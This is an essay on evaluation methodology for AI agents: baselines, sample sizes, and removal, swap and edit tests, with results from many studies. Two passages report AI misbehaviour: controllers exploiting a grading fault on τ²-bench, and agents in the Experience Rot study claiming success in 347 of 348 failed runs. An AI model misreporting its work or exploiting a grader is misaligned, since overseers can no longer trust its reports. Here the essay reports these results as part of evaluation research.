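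In a second environment, τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the controllers could also hand the task over to a human. They did so in all 6,771 decisions about retail and airline customers, and scored the same as the best fixed action. This looks like a pure action-prior shortcut, as if the controllers had learned nothing.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues traced it to the grading. To save computing time, they had cut each trial short after a fixed number of turns, and the environment's grader gives zero to any conversation that neither the agent nor the user ended. Handing over ends the conversation at once, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The controllers had learned from these scores that handing over was best, which was correct under this grading. The researchers declined to draw any conclusion about the controllers from this experiment.

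An agent that always chooses the same action is therefore a reason to check the answer key before blaming the agent. The formula for expected accuracy takes q(a) as given. If a grading fault makes one action correct in every case, q_max is 100% and a blind policy can get full marks.

### Sampling offline or leaving out the event

Two common ways to produce a blind baseline measure different things. The first, an offline sampler, needs no further calls to the model. The evaluator takes the actions the agent has already chosen, assigns them to the events at random and scores the result. Repeating this many times shows how high a score chance alone could produce, and the average score approaches Σ p(a) × q(a). Jia uses a sampler that draws from an agent's own action frequencies as a control in the benchmark that tests sensitivity and stability.

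The alternative is to give the model the usual prompt with the event removed, but the score then depends on how the model reacts to the missing event. A server agent that escalates every blank alert scores 20%. If the same agent scores 42.5% on real alerts, reading them appears to have doubled its accuracy, even though randomly choosing actions at the target's frequencies would have scored just as well.

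Jia's results show that accuracy depends heavily on what replaces the event in the prompt. In one experiment with two models and six possible actions, accuracy was 20.8% when the prompt contained only information about action frequencies, and 3.3% when it kept the event's surface details but left out the decisive information. Uniform choice among six actions would score about 17%, whatever the correct answers were. The models in the 3.3% condition must therefore have favoured actions that were seldom correct, so even a weak agent would look good compared with them.

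The error can also go in the opposite direction. If the restart tool is called "recommended_fix", a model may restart on every blank alert and score 60%. This result is useful because it shows that the rest of the prompt reveals the most common answer. But leaving out the event tests what a model can get from everything else in the prompt, so it is a poor substitute for the sampler when the question is what the agent's action frequencies alone would score.

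### How many events a comparison needs

On 100 alerts, an agent's score can easily move by several points through luck. The US standards institute NIST gives a formula for the number of independent events needed to tell an accuracy p₁ from a fixed baseline p₀ in *Sample sizes required*:

N = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, the chance that the test detects the difference if the agent's true accuracy is p₁.

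Distinguishing an accuracy of 55% from the matched sampler's 42.5% takes about 120 alerts. Distinguishing 65% from the constant baseline's 60% takes about 740, because the difference is smaller and the number of alerts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. With only 100 alerts, a test would detect that an agent with a true accuracy of 65% beats the constant baseline about one time in six. An evaluation large enough to show that an agent's actions are related to its events can therefore be far too small to show that the agent is better than a fixed rule.

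The formula treats the baseline as a known number. If the evaluator instead estimates both scores from the same alerts, it is better to compare them alert by alert, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for any two models that answer the same questions. For the agent that was right on 55 alerts in the breakdown above, this method gives a standard error of 5.4 percentage points for the difference from the constant agent's score, compared with 7.0 if the evaluator treats the two scores as independent.

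All these numbers hold only if events are independent, and alerts often come in bursts. If one failed disk sets off ten alerts, an agent that misjudges the first will probably misjudge the rest. The usual correction divides the number of events by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through the case of ρ = 0.1, where clusters of 10 give a design effect of 1.9 and clusters of 25 give 3.4. With clusters of 10, the 120 alerts needed rise to about 230, and the 740 rise to about 1,400.

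Large clusters reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is slight. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in judgments by language models, the correlation within an item was only 0.066, but each item had about 133 judgments, so the 8,387 judgments were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. Miller found a similar loss on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where the standard error that allowed for clusters was three times the ordinary one.

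Running the agent again on the same alerts doesn't solve this problem, because repetition averages out the randomness in the agent's choices but adds no new alerts. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) treats its 15 tasks as the units of analysis, although it ran each one five times in every condition. Counting every attempt separately would have wrongly made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower. The problem was larger for Liu, Jiao and colleagues, whose 120 test splits reshuffled the same 82 families of tasks. When they resampled whole families, the intervals for the controller's advantage became six to seven and a half times wider, and the interval for its lead over the best fixed action ran from −0.0005 to 0.0374.

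*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 288 starting states from 144 tasks, each run three times per condition. The 864 runs in each condition are equivalent to an estimated 400 to 550 independent runs. That is enough to detect a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points, compared with the 4 to 5 points stated in an earlier draft.

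## What an agent can score from the task type or its last action

A blind baseline uses the same action frequencies for every event. If a test mixes task types that call for different actions, an agent can beat this baseline by recognising only each event's task type.

Suppose a server agent has only two actions, restart and escalate, and receives two equally common types of alert. Restarting is right for 90% of web server alerts and 10% of database alerts, and escalating is right for the rest. Overall, each action is right half the time, so every blind policy has an expected accuracy of 50%. An agent that sees only the alert type has an expected accuracy of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% if it chooses each action as often as it is right for that type, and scores 90% if it always restarts for web server alerts and escalates for database alerts.

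Neither agent reads the logs, but Cohen's kappa is still 0.64 for the sampler and 0.80 for the fixed rule, because it corrects only for overall action frequencies. When kappa is calculated separately within each type, both values drop to 0. An agent with 85% accuracy would score well above a blind baseline but still do worse than the fixed rule. A *coarse-feature baseline* reveals this because it uses general information about the event, such as its type, but not the decisive information.

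### Choosing what the baseline may see

An evaluator can let the baseline see more and more, like someone climbing a ladder:

| The baseline also sees | Possible rule for a server agent | What the agent may be doing if it scores no better |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | Escalate database alerts | Recognising only the kind of task |
| Step number | Fetch the log first, restart at step three | Following a fixed schedule |
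| Previous action | After fetching the log, restart | Following a habitual sequence |
| Tool list | Restart if there is a restart tool, otherwise escalate | Choosing by what is available |

An agent's previous action can make its next one much easier to predict. In *AutoTool*, Jia and Li (2025) recorded 6,014 actions by an agent in ScienceWorld. Based only on how often each action occurred overall, the uncertainty about the next action was 3.50 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). Knowing the previous action reduced this to 2.52 bits, and knowing the previous two reduced it to 1.93. After "go_to", for example, the agent chose "look_around" 88.7% of the time. The 1.93 figure is probably too low, because many pairs of actions are rare, and whatever follows a pair that occurs only once looks perfectly predictable.

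These numbers are based on what the agent did, which may not have been right. But Jia and Li also built a system that skips the language model when recent actions make the next tool predictable enough. It cut costs by up to 30% while making about the same progress on tasks. The system also checks whether a tool's description fits the agent's latest thought, so it uses slightly more information than a baseline that sees only the previous action.

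*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) presents a customer-service test with 128 tools, where a uniform guess is right less than 1% of the time, but five of the tools account for half of the recorded calls. Agents can overlook changes to the tool list. In *ToolAnchor* (2026), an agent trained for text research received three new image tools and still relied mostly on its old ones, while two general-purpose models readily used the new ones.

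To choose a baseline, the evaluator has to decide which information the agent is supposed to be using. If the claim is that a server agent reads the log lines, the baseline should be given everything predictive about the alert except the log lines. If it is given less, the agent could beat it by using the server's name or the previous action. If it is also given an error code from the logs that names the fault, it has the decisive information, and an agent that only matches it might still be reading the logs properly.

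Each added feature also splits the events into smaller groups. If 100 alerts came from 100 different servers, a rule that used the answer key to pick the best action for each server would score 100% even if the server had no bearing on the correct action. The evaluator should therefore choose the action for each group on one set of events and score the rule on another.

### Splitting the information in two

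Mutual information, written I(event; action), is the number of bits that knowing the event removes from uncertainty about the action. When the event fixes the type, it splits into two parts:

I(event; action) = I(type; action) + I(event; action | type).

The first part is the information the type alone gives about the action. The second is the information the rest of the event adds once the type is known. They add up to the total because the event determines its type, so learning the type and then the details gives the same information as learning the whole event at once. A previous action can count as a "type" here only if the event includes the history of the task up to that step.

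In the example with two types of alert, the split looks like this:

| Agent | Accuracy | Total bits | From the type | From the rest of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler matched within each type | 82% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Best fixed action for each type | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reader of the log | 100% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Identifier agent, matched within each type | 82% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

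All four agents restart on half of the alerts, so the total does not distinguish the fixed rule from the reader, but the last column of the table does. Only accuracy distinguishes the reader from the identifier agent, whose actions depend on the serial number.

A test can also keep the last column near zero whatever the agent is capable of. Research on robots that act on a camera image and a written instruction shows how. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) applies the same rule to such robots, splitting the information behind an action into what the image provides and what the instruction adds. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, point out a limit on what the instruction can add:

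I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene),

where H is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the robot has seen the scene. If a bottle in view always means "pick up the bottle", nothing remains, and the robot gains nothing by reading. *APT* (2026) derives the consequence for training: the best policy that never sees an instruction has an error at most that much larger than the best policy that does.

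Lian and colleagues trained robot policies without instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy with instructions. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, the gap was also small in the three parts where each scene was paired with one task (90.2% without instructions against 97.8% with them, 99.6% against 98.8%, and 86.0% against 92.0%). In the fourth part, where the same bowls, stove and drawer could be used for several tasks, success was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

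Lian and colleagues conclude that standard training often produces policies that ignore language. That conclusion seems too broad, since a policy could hardly score 97.4% in the fourth part without following its instructions. The other three parts were poor tests of whether it could do so. A test of context use therefore needs several different correct actions within each type, in fairly even proportions. In the alert example, the 90/10 split means that a perfect score is only 10 percentage points higher than the type rule's score.

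### Navigation agents with missing inputs

Researchers in robot navigation had encountered weak baselines several years earlier. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) took published agents that normally received images, language and their own previous action, and retrained them with the images, the language or both replaced by zeros. This is a fairer comparison than giving an already trained model a blank alert, because the retrained agent learns to make the best use of its remaining inputs.

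In one task, agents followed written directions such as "walk past the bar and turn right" through photographed houses. An agent that received only its previous action and the currently possible moves reached the goal 17.1% of the time in houses it had not trained on. The published baseline, which picked a random direction and walked up to five steps, reached it 16.3% of the time, and the full agent 19.6%. In another task, agents had to find a fridge, bin or microwave in a simulated kitchen. The action-only agent succeeded in 2.88% of unfamiliar rooms, against 1.54% for random moves and 18.08% for the full agent.

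These leads over the baselines are small, and in the photographed houses they depended on the training method. The agents had trained by teacher forcing, which moves an agent along the correct route whatever it predicts, so the previous action it receives as input is always correct. When Thomason and colleagues let the agents follow their own choices during training, the action-only agent fell to 3.2%, while the full agent rose to 21.8%.

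Their question-answering results are stronger evidence. An agent had to answer questions about a simulated house, such as what colour the bathtub was. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, a model that saw only the question scored 48.8%, and the full model scored 64.0%. Comparing the full model only with the most common answer would overstate its gain from context, because a model that never sees the house gets about 29 of the 44 points between them.

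Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, found a similar pattern when they moved the direction-following task into continuous 3D space, where a route takes about 56 small actions. They included a sampler that drew actions at the training frequencies (68% forward, 15% left, 15% right and 2% stop), and it reached the goal about 3% of the time in unfamiliar houses. Their basic model reached it 20% of the time, but the same model trained without directions reached it 17% of the time, so most of the model's advantage over the sampler did not depend on directions.

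Krantz and colleagues attribute this to regularities in the routes. The sampler could not exploit them because it kept getting stuck on obstacles, while a model with depth images could move freely. The directions made more difference in familiar houses (25% against 18%).

The action frequencies also show why single steps and whole tasks need separate baselines. A policy that always moved forward would match about 68% of the actions on the training routes, but it would never complete a route, because the agent has to stop at the goal.

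How much a coarse feature helps an agent depends on where the agent is tested. In *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019), agents looked for a room with the help of a recorded conversation between two people. In familiar houses, an agent that saw only images got 5.72 metres closer to the goal, and one that also had the conversation got 5.92 metres closer. In new houses the figures were 1.74 and 2.35 metres, and this difference was statistically significant. The image-only agent had memorised the familiar houses, so the conversation's benefit could be measured only in new ones.

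### Agents that keep to an earlier choice

Repeating the last action works well until something changes. Language agents often settle early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two helpers for 50 rounds, usually committed to one within the first few, and in many runs stayed with the worse one. An evaluator can test whether an agent responds to feedback or only repeats itself by changing the best action partway through a run.

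*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Agents handled 90 scheduling requests in one session, using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the others failed without explanation. The working group changed after request 15. After request 40, Ye made copies of each session and continued them under different conditions. Among them were a copy that kept the same working group and one that switched to a group that had never worked before. The unchanged copy is a control, because repeating the previous choice is still correct there.

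The table shows how many of the next 25 requests the agents completed, over 16 sessions per model. The last column gives the share of periods after a possible change in which the agent used exactly the same combination of tool groups every time.

| Model | Completed, no change | Completed, new working group | Periods with one unvarying routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.5 | 100% | 60% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 50% |
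| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 9% |

In one session, DeepSeek chose the first group at the start and never switched. When a different group became the working one after request 40, DeepSeek wrote "All failed", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool instead and drafted the email. It did much the same for the next 24 requests. The failures were in its context, so this is an overlooked failure as Jiang and colleagues define it, although the agent would have had to try another group to learn which one worked.

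GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with others, which takes extra calls but gets the task done. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in a smaller trial of six sessions and completed 99% of requests after the change to a new group. A low share of calls to the working group can therefore result from either caution or habit.

Clearer error messages made little difference in a small follow-up with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. Ye's main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group in successive periods. When Ye explicitly told the agents to reuse whatever had just worked, and to change groups after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. The same instruction hardly helped MiMo, which went from 0.13 to 0.15, or Gemini, which went from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow the feedback but did not do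 so reliably by default.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the new answer, which in Ye's test it has to search for. Six models scheduled a calendar event, and the service then silently changed, for example by renaming the field "attendees" to "guests". For the next event, the tool's definition listed the new name, but many agents copied "attendees" from their earlier call. The service accepted these calls and stored the events without participants.

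Agents with outdated experience succeeded in 49% of tasks when the definition showed the change, and in as few as 26% when they had to look it up. Agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, and agents whose earlier task had used the current version always succeeded. The outdated call therefore misled the agents. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent reported that it had done the task.

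Other results show that agents can abandon an old choice. In *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), tools have random names, and some names move to different tools between tasks. A call under an old name then runs a different tool, so the mistake is easier to notice than in Xu and colleagues' calendar. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes despite these changes. With the changes, completion fell from 100% to 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 45% to 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar spread for broken tools: Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model switched to the intended substitute in over 77% of cases, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in under 45%. Evaluators therefore have to measure persistence for each agent rather than assume a typical level.

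### When coarse features are legitimate context

The task type and the previous action are part of the context, and a competent agent should often rely on them. It may therefore seem unfair to give them to a baseline and then deny the agent credit for using them. In one of Kher and colleagues' tests, for example, a banking agent has to unlock a sensitive tool before using it, so the previous action ought to determine the next one.

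Kher and colleagues show that such information can improve an agent. Their system looks up which tools followed the same sequence of calls in earlier successful runs, ranks them and shows the model only the top few. On the test with 128 tools, GPT-5.4 chose the right tool 61.9% of the time when it saw five candidates, compared with 57.2% when it saw the whole list. The previous calls narrowed the options, but in ranking them the system learned to give past frequencies only about 2% of the weight and the rest to how closely the current conversation resembled earlier ones.

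An agent is therefore not wrong to use a coarse feature, but doing so limits what we can conclude from its score. If a company claims only that its server agent usually picks the right action, 90% accuracy supports the claim however the agent achieved it, and a blind baseline is a fair comparison. If the company claims that the agent diagnoses faults from the log, the agent has to beat the rule that uses only the type of server. Likewise, if the claim is that a trading agent judges individual news items, the agent has to beat a baseline that uses only the type of news.

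The difference between these claims matters in practice when conditions change. Suppose a software update changes the web servers so that half of their alerts need escalation. The rule that restarts every web server drops from 90% to 50% on web server alerts, and from 90% to 70% overall. An agent that reads the log can stay at 100%, which would widen its overall lead from 10 percentage points to 30.

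## Removing, swapping and editing the event information

An agent that beats a strong coarse-feature baseline is using something that isn't in the baseline's inputs, but its score doesn't show what. To find out, an evaluator can change part of the context and run the agent again. The table lists five such changes to a server alert.

| Change | What stays the same | What the reader does | How the result can mislead |
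|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the log lines | Serial number, server name, instructions and tools | Asks for the log, or restarts because that is most often right | The agent may be reacting to the gap itself |
| Swap in another alert's log lines | The same items, plus the format of the log | Takes the action that the other alert needs | The other alert may need the same action |
| Edit the decisive detail | Every other line | Moves to the new right action | The agent may react to any edit |
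| Edit an irrelevant detail | The decisive detail | Keeps its action | An agent that reads nothing also passes |
| Reword the log | Its meaning | Keeps its action | The new wording may change the meaning |

Under all five changes, the sampler draws from the same probabilities as before and the constant agent restarts.

### Removing the decisive information

Removal imitates the common problem of a missing record. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested three agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. In each of 43 cases, the agent had to check certain records before taking a single action. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, the agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in about half of the cases. In 22 cases, the researchers instead changed a field to rule out the action, which lowered the rate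 by 55 to 70 points.

The sampler would have acted as often as before, so the drop shows that these agents' actions depended on the records. Since acting on the base rate is sometimes the best available choice, the evaluator has to decide in advance what an agent should do when the information is missing.

The result also depends on how the agent learns that the record is missing. In another condition, the record was still missing, but the requester claimed that someone had checked it and found it satisfactory. The number of cases in which the agents acted fell from 23 to 6 for DeepSeek, from 20 to 10 for GLM and from 23 to 6 for Qwen, although the claim should, if anything, have encouraged them to act. Perhaps it drew attention to the missing record.

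### Real and invented market data

Even if removing information has a large effect, the agent may not have used what the information said. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether the price of an asset such as Bitcoin would be higher a few weeks later, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a forecast, search the web or decline to answer, and declining was correct. They saw 24 cases, each with several versions of a panel of market data:

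| Panel | Share of responses that gave a forecast |
|---|---|
| Short panel with the price, its recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel with six indicators taken from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every figure invented | 36.8% |

The invented figures were the asset's values from other dates, adjusted to agree with one another. They raised the forecast rate almost as much as the real figures did. The rate was 0.8 points lower with the full invented panel than with the full real one, with a 90% interval from 4.5 points lower to 2.7 points higher. The models were responding to the amount of data, not its content. In a related test of seven models, the rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven. An evaluator who only removed the extra figures from the real panel would see the forecast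 rate fall from 37.6% to 24.5%, and might conclude that the models had been using those figures.

Three Claude models account for most of this effect. They gave forecasts in 1.4% of cases with the short panel and in 40.3% with either the real panel or the fully invented one. Of the other models, three gave a forecast almost every time and four never did, although most answers from one of those four were unreadable.

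The models could read the panels. They were right 99.9% of the time when Aggarwal asked questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. In the forecasting task, declining was correct whatever the figures were, so the models might still use decisive information if they had it. The experiment does show that a removal test can suggest context use where there is none.

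The models did respond differently when a panel was obviously wrong. In a separate set of 40 cases, they gave forecasts 54.0% of the time with a full panel, 3.5% with a panel for a different asset, and 6.5% with no data.

### Swapping in another event's information

A swap replaces the content of the event information but keeps its form, so an agent that responds only to the presence of data will act as before. The new information has to fit the rest of the context. If the new log names a different server, an agent may report an error, which shows that it noticed the mismatch but not whether it can diagnose faults.

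Suppose an evaluator randomly reassigns the log lines of the 100 alerts so that no alert keeps its own. Call the alert that supplies the lines the *donor* and the alert that receives them the *host*. If the host needs a restart, 59 of the 99 possible donors also need one. Counting all four actions in this way, the chance that host and donor need the same action is

(60 × 59 + 20 × 19 + 15 × 14 + 5 × 4) / (100 × 99) = 41.9%.

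The reader always takes the action that fits the donor's log, which is also the right action for the host about 42% of the time. If every donor needs a different action from its host, the reader scores zero. This requires using some logs more than once, because 60 alerts need a restart and only 40 alerts can serve as their donors. If each log were used only once, at least 20 restart alerts would receive another restart alert's log, and the reader would score at least 20%.

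In the table, "different donors" means that restart alerts receive logs from the other three groups, in proportion to the groups' sizes, and all other alerts receive restart logs.

| Agent | Accuracy without a swap | Random donors: right for host | Random donors: right for donor | Different donors: right for host | Different donors: right for donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 100% | 42% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
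| Sampler | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 34% |
| Constant agent | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The reader's accuracy drops by 58 or 100 points depending on the choice of donors, although it behaves the same way in both cases. A better measure is how often an agent's action is right for the donor, and the reader scores 100% on this with either choice. This measure still needs a baseline, because the constant agent's action is right for the donor 40% or 60% of the time without reading anything.

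An example from outside agent research shows how much this measure can matter. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) tested a model that judged which points in space a solid object occupied. It replaced some of the model's observations with those of another object of the same kind (the donor), and 63% of the model's confident judgments survived. The two objects overlapped in many places. At points that the donor also filled, 90% of the judgments survived, compared with 2% at points that it left empty. The 63% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model largely ignored the new observations.

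A single donor may also be unusual. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Observation-Calibrated Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a swap that replaces one observation with one from each of five donors in turn, leaves the rest of the record unchanged, and averages the effects.

### Correct, missing and wrong search results

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared removal with swapping directly in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. Their agents had the same prompt, tools and number of steps in every condition. Only the information the tools returned varied, and it was either correct, missing or wrong. In the main search tests, the wrong results were paragraphs from other pages.

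HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and the F1 score measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. FEVER tasks involve judging whether evidence supports a claim. GSM8K consists of school math problems, for which the agent had a calculator.

| Model and test | Correct results | No results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
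| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER (% correct) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K (% correct) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent with an unreliable tool can do worse than one whose tool returns nothing, and the scores support this. The scores are also evidence that the agents used their context, because an agent that ignored its tool's results would have scored the same in all three columns. Removal alone would have understated how much the agents used those results. GPT-4o lost 13 points when its search results were missing, probably because it knew many of the answers from training, but 63 when they were wrong.

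These scores compare each answer with the correct answer to the original question, so they can't show whether an agent followed the wrong text, became confused or never reached an answer. To tell these apart, the evaluator would need to swap in passages that clearly support a different answer and count how often the agent gives it.

The agents could also recover from a wrong first search result. When later searches could return correct text, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, close to the 44.8 it scored when all the results were correct. It scored 9.5 when all the results were wrong but on a related topic.

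### A permutation test

Some of an agent's actions will match the donor by luck. A permutation test estimates how many, using the agent's own actions:

1. Give the agent the 100 alerts with swapped logs. For each one, record the agent's action and the action that the donor's log calls for.
2. Count the matches.
3. Shuffle the agent's actions so that each one belongs to a random alert, and count the matches again.
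4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
5. Let *b* be the number of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real pairing. The p-value is (*b* + 1) / (999 + 1).

A small p-value means that the agent's actions would rarely fit the logs this well if the two were unrelated. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. Without this correction, the p-value can be zero, and false alarms become too common. For example, an evaluator using only 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold would raise a false alarm 9.5% of the time.

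The same test works on ordinary alerts if step 1 records the correct action instead of the donor's. The two agents discussed earlier were each right on 55 of 100 alerts. For the agent whose action frequencies match the target distribution, the shuffles average 42.5 correct actions, and about one in a thousand reaches 55 or more. For the agent that restarts on 90 alerts, the shuffles average 55.6, and about two thirds reach 55.

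The evaluator can test whether an agent uses more than the type of alert by shuffling actions only among alerts of the same type. The test assumes that the alerts in each shuffle are interchangeable, so if alerts come in bursts, the evaluator should keep only one from each burst or shuffle whole bursts of equal size.

### Editing a single detail

A swap replaces the whole log, so it takes a smaller edit to show which line the agent relied on. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) uses pairs of laboratory records that differ in one decisive value. In one pair, both records contain the same events, but the researcher fixed the analysis plan before seeing the outcome in one record and after seeing it in the other. The result can count as confirmation only if the plan came first. For every pair, the benchmark specifies in advance whether the right decision should change or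 stay the same.

An evaluator should count how often the agent gets both alerts in a pair right. If the original alert needs a restart and the edited one needs a roll-back, the constant agent gets half the alerts right but none of the pairs. The sampler gets 32.5% of the alerts right, but only 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% of the pairs. The reader gets every pair right.

An agent might also respond to any edit, regardless of its content. To control for this, Pan and Chen damage the decisive part of a record and then either repair it or make the same kind of repair somewhere irrelevant. If both repairs help equally, the agent isn't relying on the decisive part. In their tests, the correct repair raised scores by 18.6 points more on average than the irrelevant one.

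Agents can be much better at handling edits that should not change an answer than edits that should. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested a trained question-answering agent on six kinds of edit, with 300 pairs of each. The agent responded correctly to 92% of rewordings, but to an average of 69% of edits that deleted a fact or changed a value, a relation or the scope of a statement.

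In one deletion, the original evidence was that Mara Lin had founded a museum and was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers removed her birthplace, the agent correctly replied that it was no longer in the evidence, while an agent trained by another method still answered "Bellhaven". Edits to scope were harder, and the agent answered 62% of them correctly. In one, when told that not all six sensors had passed a test, the agent concluded that some had, which doesn't follow.

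Before making irrelevant edits, the evaluator has to decide what is irrelevant. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) altered the prices, ratings, viewing order and short added messages on web pages before shopping agents saw them. Agents chose between two products in more than 80,000 trials across 17 models. Some changes shifted their choices by more than 90 percentage points, compared with about 4 to 10 points for people.

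Price and some of the added messages, such as free shipping or a ban on returns, are sensible grounds for choosing between products, though Cherep and colleagues describe their effects as biases. Viewing order is a better example of an irrelevant detail, but if two products have the same price and rating, choosing the one seen first may do the buyer little harm. A stronger test of stability would use a pair in which one product is clearly better.

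Making the same edit in cases where it should matter little also provides a control. Liao (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, changed only whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The agents' actions changed in 5.4% of cases where the text competed with valid evidence, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that evidence and gave the agents little reason to act differently.

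An edit can change how an agent works without changing what it decides. When Lin and colleagues added irrelevant records to tasks that already lacked a decisive record, the agents made about one more lookup per task, but how often they acted did not detectably change. An evaluator would therefore have reached a different conclusion by counting tool calls than by counting actions.

### How often actions change anyway

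An agent's action can change between two runs on the same alert. For the sampler, this happens with probability 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. The *noise floor* is the rate at which actions change without any relevant edit, and the effect of an edit has to exceed it.

Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always pick its most probable token, does not remove this noise. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, reports two runs of the same model at temperature 0 in which 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%, changed between pass and fail. Total scores vary less, because tasks that change in opposite directions partly cancel out. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst totals differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings.

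Small differences also grow as a task goes on. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, saved coding tasks partway through and had the same model continue from there at temperature 0. The next action differed from the original run in 5.6% of cases for one model and 35.2% for another. By the end of the task, 53% of the first model's runs and 96% of the second's had departed from the original at some point. The effect of an edit is therefore easiest to assess from the first action after it.

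This noise complicates a removal test in *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which deletes one of ten documents that a search agent has found and replays the rest of the task. The paper attributes every later difference to the missing document. To justify this, the evaluator would also need to replay the task without deleting anything and compare how often each kind of replay differs from the original run.

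Repeating the same prompt is still not a sufficient control, because models also react to changes in wording that keep the meaning the same. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam cases. Changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% does not by itself show gender bias.

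Yang and colleagues then re-examined an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits changed answers more than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer detectable when the researchers compared it with the effect of rewording.

The rewording should change about as much text as the edit. On one question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the researchers increased the proportion of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%. A long rewording could therefore make a short but important edit appear to have no effect. The evaluator should also check that the method can detect an obvious effect. When the researchers asked whether the patient was male, changing the gender altered 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 points more than rewording did.

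The result from one rewording may not hold for others. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents had access to records but no specific task. In 60% of runs with the original prompt, a Qwen model said it needed an instruction. This fell to 0% with one rewording and rose to 100% with another, in ten runs of each. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses seven kinds of edit that should preserve meaning, so its results depend less on any one of them. For tasks with several steps, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state, such as whether the agent booked the right meeting, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same result.

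Two edits can also change the same number of answers in different ways. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that simply counting how often a model changes its answer when a user challenges it doesn't distinguish corrected mistakes from abandoned right answers. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model decided whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did. But changing the person to a woman consistently raised the probability the model gave to "nurse", usually by too little to change its answer.

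For a single alert, an evaluator can combine these controls in a permutation test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect several outputs from each of two prompts, pool them and repeatedly shuffle the prompt labels. Their method compares the meaning of longer texts, but counting actions is enough for a server agent.

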